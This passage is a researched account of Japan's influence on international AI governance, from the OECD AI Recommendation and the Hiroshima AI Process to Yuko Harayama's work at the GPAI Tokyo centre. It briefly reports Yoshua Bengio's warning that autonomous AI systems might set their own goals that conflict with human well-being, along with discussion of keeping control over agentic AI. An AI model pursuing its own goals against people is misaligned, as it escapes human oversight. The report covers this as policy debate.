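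The draft then had seven principles: human-centred AI, diversity, education, the free flow of data, privacy and security, restraint by public authorities, and clear legal rights. Hirano pointed out that the passage on "bias" was about data accumulating in a few countries and companies, and suggested that the draft oppose unjustified discrimination, as Europeans and Americans did. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, wanted human dignity among the basic values. Arisa Ema, who had sat on Harayama's board, complained that the draft left out dialogue, although people with different values were bound to disagree. Members also argued about whether individuals should control their own data. Fukuoka thought such control conflicted with the free flow of data and was only a means of protecting privacy.

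Harayama did not attend, though Ema and Yutaka Matsuo from her board were members. The attendance list covers only one meeting, so she could have contributed at another time, but Sudo, Kitano and the Cabinet Office's staff were in charge.

Sudo opened the meeting by saying he hoped the council's work could be of use at the G20. He and Hirano were also on the OECD group, so each body could easily learn of the other's ideas. The OECD did not need Kitano's two sets of principles as a model for the two similar halves of its Recommendation, because by TUAC's account the experts' brief in September already ran from democratic values to "guidelines for policy frameworks". There is better evidence that the OECD influenced the council, since the OECD's 2024 report lists the council's discussions among the places where Japan used the OECD principles. The Social Principles came out two months before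 the Recommendation, so if the council used the OECD principles before finishing its own, it must have worked from drafts.

### How much came from Japan

OECD officials have credited Japan with helping to start the work. Jerry Sheehan, the director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024 that it began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan". Digital Watch's *AI* (2017) reports that Min, speaking in Geneva, thanked the ministry for its support and mentioned its early interest in the 2016 event in Paris. These were polite remarks, one to a Japanese magazine and the other at a session the ministry had helped organise, but they are consistent with what the ministry did. It paid for the 2016 forum, partnered in the 2017 conference and seconded an official. Japan's influence on whether and when the OECD took up AI is well established.

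Japan's influence on the wording is much harder to show. Transparency, privacy, security, safety and accountability appear in both the Japanese ministry's sheet and the 2019 Recommendation, but these principles were already common by 2018. The IEEE, an engineers' association, had been discussing ethical design since 2015, and Microsoft had presented its own principles at the 2016 forum. The ministry also modelled its sheet on the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security, and the Recommendation cites the OECD's standards in the same two fields. Some of what looks like a Japanese contribution may therefore have come from the OECD's own earlier work.

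Unusual features shared with Japan's lists would be better evidence of Japanese influence than common ones, which the OECD could have reached independently. The unusual items in Japan's lists were user assistance, controllability and, from 2017, collaboration between systems. The OECD kept none of them as a principle. Traces remain in its wording on human determination, the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and the call for standards for "interoperable" AI, but each could have come from another source.

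The general approach of the Japanese guidelines is closer to that of the Recommendation. In Geneva, vice-minister Masahiko Tominaga listed five core values behind the ministry's guidelines: human-centred, non-binding, balanced between benefits and risks, neutral between technologies, and open to constant revision. Most of this would also describe the Recommendation. Two of these similarities may have other sources, though, since every OECD Recommendation is non-binding and the G7 had adopted the human-centred vocabulary in Turin. Most likely, Japan got the OECD to write principles of roughly this kind, and many contributors then chose the contents.

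### What non-binding principles have changed

The Recommendation is not binding, and Sheehan accepted that the OECD has no formal way to enforce it. Instead, countries report their policies to a public database, where others can compare them, and the OECD reviews the Recommendation about every five years.

In its 2024 review, the OECD found "progress" on each of the ten items. Only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017, but by January 2024 the OECD counted 41 among the countries that had signed up to the Recommendation. Its database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

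These numbers show that governments have been busy with AI, but they would have been anyway. The OECD sorted national policies under its principles after the fact, and some of its examples predate the 2019 Recommendation, so they cannot be results of it. These include a 2016 French law on algorithms in government and Japan's own guidelines for AI research and development.

The answers to the OECD's questionnaire are more informative. Most adherents reported benefits, such as a common starting point for national policy. Some said the principles were too general to turn easily into practical measures, and several thought regulation was also needed. Only seventeen adherents answered the question about the opportunities of advanced AI, and only seven answered the one about its risks, so the replies may not represent the rest. Costa Rica has since led work on a toolkit to help countries apply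 the principles, as Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* describes.

The clearest effect is on law, through the definition of an "AI system". The OECD updated that definition in November 2023 to cover systems that generate content. The European Union put it into its binding AI Act, and the Council of Europe used it in a treaty. The principles have had no comparable success, so the subgroup that worked on defining AI may have done the expert group's most consequential work.

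The number of adherents has grown slowly. In December 2023 there were 46, including 38 OECD members and eight other countries, among them Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* puts the number of non-members at ten, now including Saudi Arabia, which would make 48. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and the text it joined asks AI actors to respect democratic values, so a government can evidently sign up without intending to carry out every provision.

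## Harayama at the GPAI Tokyo centre since 2024

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments and experts, started work in June 2020, a year after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. Harayama co-chaired its working group on the future of work from 2020 to 2021. The University of Tokyo's *GPAI Future of Work* (2024) summarises a talk in which she explained that the OECD principles had prompted discussions in the G7, and that Canada and France then led the founding of GPAI.

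Harayama was by then an executive director of RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. Her co-chair was Wilhelm Bauer of Germany's Fraunhofer institutes. Harayama and Bauer listed 27 experts from 15 countries in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work*, including trade unionists and Arisa Ema, who had been on Harayama's old advisory board. The group's first job was to collect real cases of AI in companies, much as the board had started from particular uses of AI in 2016.

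From 2021, Japanese university students did interviews for the group. In fiscal 2024 they gathered 34 cases from 11 industries, according to the University of Tokyo's *GPAI Future of Work* (2025). Half of the cases involved systems that help people make decisions, and 42 per cent involved systems that replace people's mental work in serving others, such as digital assistants in customer service. Ema suspected that the students had favoured the kinds of AI they saw in the news, so the percentages are weak evidence about Japanese business as a whole.

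### A second round through the G7 and the OECD

When Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, generative AI (systems that produce text or images) had become a political subject. In May the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on guidance for developers of advanced AI. They welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct on 30 October, and their digital ministers endorsed the complete package on 1 December.

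*Shaping Global AI Governance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the four parts of the package. The first is an OECD report on generative AI. The second is a set of twelve principles for everyone involved with advanced AI, and the third is the code, which turns eleven of those principles into more detailed instructions for developers. The fourth is a programme of joint projects. Under the code, developers should test their systems throughout the lifecycle, watch for misuse after release, report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

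In 2016 the G7 had put principles in an annex that three members supported. This time all members agreed on a code within months. The G7 wrote the guidance itself, and the OECD provided analysis. At an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that supported the process.

The code is not legally binding, but CSIS argued that it could still influence companies because contracts might refer to it, courts might consider it when deciding liability, and governments might write parts of it into law. The package also avoids a strict definition of advanced AI. The Communications ministry's draft guidelines drew a similar complaint in 2017, but the problem is smaller here because the code covers far fewer companies.

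Japan also chaired GPAI for about a year, until December 2023. As chair, it proposed a third support centre for GPAI's experts, in Tokyo, to join those in Paris and Montreal. The centre was to support research on putting the Hiroshima texts into practice and gather evidence on generative AI for policymakers. MIC's *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) recounts that the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December welcomed projects backed by the "forthcoming GPAI Tokyo Center". GPAI's ministerial council approved the centre twelve days later. Chairing both the G7 and GPAI probably made this easier for Japan to arrange.

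The centre opened on 1 July 2024 with Harayama as its first secretary general. Its host is the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute under the Communications ministry. Harayama had worked alongside that ministry in 2016, when she was at the Cabinet Office. NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) describes the centre's job as "operational and administrative assistance" for the experts' research and projects. The centre does not make rules, and member governments approve GPAI's workplan.

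GPAI joined forces with the OECD in the same month. In *Advancing human-centric AI*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, Harayama and Perset (2025) wrote that the two had been "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated". The merger was meant to combine the OECD's policy work with GPAI's practical projects, and it gave all GPAI members equal status. GPAI had 29 members in June 2024, counting the European Union. By February 2026 it had 46 countries, according to the OECD's secretary-general in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Much of this growth came from the merger, which brought in OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI.

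### The SAFE project

The centre's first main task was SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI), which GPAI had put in its 2024 workplan as a project based on the Hiroshima AI Process. GPAI Tokyo Centre's *SAFE Project* sets out three steps: identify the people and companies working on AI safety, assess what they offer, and "deploy" the solutions. Deployment meant presenting the solutions to GPAI's member countries and partners, so the project could complete its programme without any developer changing a product.

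The centre invited about 400 experts and selected 18. Led by two GPAI experts, Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, they worked on the technical safety of large language models, the data behind those models, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. The 2017 report by Harayama's advisory board had covered AI surpassing humans in a boxed section, so the separate AGI track shows how much higher a priority the subject had become.

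At the experts' first full meeting, in October 2024, some worried that policymakers were falling behind, and they wanted contact with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Harayama replied that cooperation had begun. According to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024), she said the institutes would first coordinate with one another and then work with outside organisations such as GPAI.

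SAFE finished its work at the end of 2024, having produced two reports and a searchable database of risks and possible remedies. The reports then needed approval from the OECD and GPAI, and the centre announced their publication in September 2025. Nine months is a long delay for a survey of generative AI, and it resulted from working through an intergovernmental body.

### The Tokyo workshop and the plenaries of 2025

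The centre held its first international conference, the Tokyo Innovation Workshop, on 28 and 29 May 2025. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part, 137 of them in person. The largest group, at 44 per cent, came from government agencies. Hiroaki Kitano, who had helped write Japan's Social Principles, gave the keynote. The participants split into twelve groups to draft projects on four subjects: AI in poorer countries, open-source AI, AI for neglected languages and cultures, and the compatibility of countries' rules.

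GPAI Tokyo Centre's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a practical complaint from the compatibility group. Companies face the OECD principles, an American risk framework, international technical standards, European codes and the Hiroshima code. Existing comparisons match the general principles of these texts, but practitioners still struggle to work out what else they must do to satisfy each one. The group proposed a detailed map of the actions each text requires. Japan's own approach partly created this problem, because voluntary texts are easier to agree on than laws and so they multiply.

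Another group proposed "AI living labs", where countries could test uses of AI and share the results. When Harayama co-chaired the working group, she had promoted something similar, a virtual lab where companies could try out ideas. She told ActuIA, a French AI news site, that she hoped it would be "a source of inspiration". It may have influenced the 2025 proposal, though living labs are a common research method.

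The centre surveyed participants afterwards and received 76 replies. Over 90 per cent of respondents were satisfied with the discussions. The centre's *GPAI Associated Project Updates* reports that 36 per cent mainly wanted to meet experts they did not know, while 15 per cent hoped to build consensus for later GPAI and OECD meetings. On these figures, the workshop was more useful for making contacts than for preparing agreements.

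In Paris in June 2025, Harayama's centre reported on the workshop to GPAI's plenary, a twice-yearly meeting of member governments. In November it presented two of the proposals to the next plenary: the initiative for poorer countries and a consortium to build datasets for languages that AI serves badly. GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) lists "Multilingual & Multicultural AI" among the projects the OECD's secretariat proposed for 2026, so at least one idea from Tokyo had reached a draft workplan within six months.

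### Agentic AI and the work of 2026

Since SAFE, the centre's main project, run with the OECD's secretariat, has been on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. In November 2025 Harayama and Merve Hickok, a guest researcher at the centre, presented a plan to collect examples from companies, and the experts discussed covering more regions and subjects. Harayama reported on the choice of companies to the GPAI Council in New Delhi in February 2026. At the June plenary she presented an analysis of interviews from various countries (GPAI Tokyo Centre, *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2026).

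The student interviews have continued as a project of their own. In fiscal 2025, about 40 students studied more than 15 companies and organisations. One found that translation software cut translators' workload by up to 70 per cent, but that clients often paid too little to have machine translations corrected. In the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the FY2025 Activity Reporting Session for the Student Communities Project*, Harayama said the project's ultimate goal was to bring such findings into GPAI's international discussions.

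In May 2026 the workshop series moved to Rio de Janeiro, its first time outside the three centres' home cities. Harayama facilitated the discussion on cultural diversity and AI training. Groups of experts were to turn the ideas into proposals for GPAI's 2027 workplan. GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026) lists the workplan on the agenda for the December 2026 plenary. By the time of the workshop, the Tokyo centre had changed its name from GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center to Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community. Harayama is still its secretary general.

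### Harayama's views since 2019

Harayama's published statements on AI governance since 2019 are few. Most are recorded only as a sentence or two in an organiser's summary, and together they do not form a fully developed position.

Her clearest remarks on regulation come from a symposium that the Nikkei newspaper group held in February 2025. In GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Keynote Dialogue at the Generative AI Symposium* (2025), she warned that "Excessive regulation could hinder technological development" but also that disorderly progress would increase the risks to society. She argued that governments should coordinate their policies, with GPAI as one place to do it, because different rules in each country would disrupt business and research. Few officials would disagree, but she did not say which rules would be excessive.

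Other speakers at events she attended were more specific. Three days later she moderated a roundtable in Paris on AI safety institutions. At the same event, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for clear red lines on AI behaviour and for regulation before systems cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, warned that autonomous systems might set their own goals that conflict with human well-being. GPAI Tokyo Centre's *GRASP/SAFE Mapping Launch Event* (2025) reports their arguments but not Harayama's opinion of them.

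Harayama said more about control in March 2025, when Ema asked her to explain agentic AI at a University of Tokyo webinar. She distinguished between AI assistants, agents that act on a person's command, and agentic AI, which approaches full autonomy. She asked whether AI could have agency as humans do, and argued that people first had to consider how much control they could keep. According to the university's summary, she called this question urgent and no longer one for the distant future.

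In 2016 she had mentioned off switches as a way for people to refuse AI. By 2025 her emphasis had shifted, and she was also asking whether people could control a system that acts without them, which is closer to the Communications ministry's old principle of controllability. The pace of progress had surprised her too, and in a June 2024 foreword to a report by GPAI (2024) she wrote that AI's evolution "has far exceeded our imagination".

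Her case for international cooperation has also shifted. In 2016 she wanted Japan to influence debates in other countries before those countries' decisions affected Japan. In 2025 she stressed the burden that conflicting rules place on companies and researchers. Her method has changed less. She still starts from particular uses of AI, wants people outside the field to take part, and prefers to work through international bodies.

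In June 2025 the Communications ministry gave Harayama an award for raising Japan's international presence. GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Dr. HARAYAMA Yuko Receives MIC Minister's Award* (2025) lists the reasons as her leadership of the centre and her part in discussions of UNESCO's AI ethics principles and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The list does not include the 2016 advisory board or the OECD Recommendation. The award is evidence that the ministry valued her work, but the ministry also had an interest in the centre's success because its own institute hosts the centre.

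### Company reports and Takaichi's position

Japan's approach still relies on voluntary commitments, and the Hiroshima AI Process now lets the public examine them. At the G7's request, the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025 in which organisations describe how they apply the code of conduct. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, count 25 reports published in 2025.

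A second version followed in late May 2026. It has seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI content, and it takes account of AI agents. It adds tick-box answers to some of the written ones to make companies easier to compare. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. The increase is encouraging, but the two totals are not directly comparable because the OECD had also simplified the form to attract smaller companies and a wider range of businesses.

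The Hiroshima framework collects information that companies volunteer, without the independent certification that the Communications ministry once considered. Readers can compare these disclosures but have to take much of the information on trust.

Takaichi, who made the 2016 proposal, has continued to support international cooperation as prime minister. On 28 October 2026 she announced a high-level AI dialogue with Germany, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. On 9 November she spoke online to a meeting on AI security that the French government hosted. She named cyberattacks and loss of control among the new dangers and called for more international discussion of how to promote innovation while managing risk. She also said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*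 (Jiji Press, 2026).

According to Ziegler (2026), *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, an article on Sumikai, a German-language site for news from Japan, the Japanese prime minister did not sign the meeting's final document. According to the headline, she also did not agree to international rules. Jiji's account mentions neither a final document nor a signature, so the claim remains unconfirmed, and it is not enough to show that Japan has turned away from international agreements on AI.
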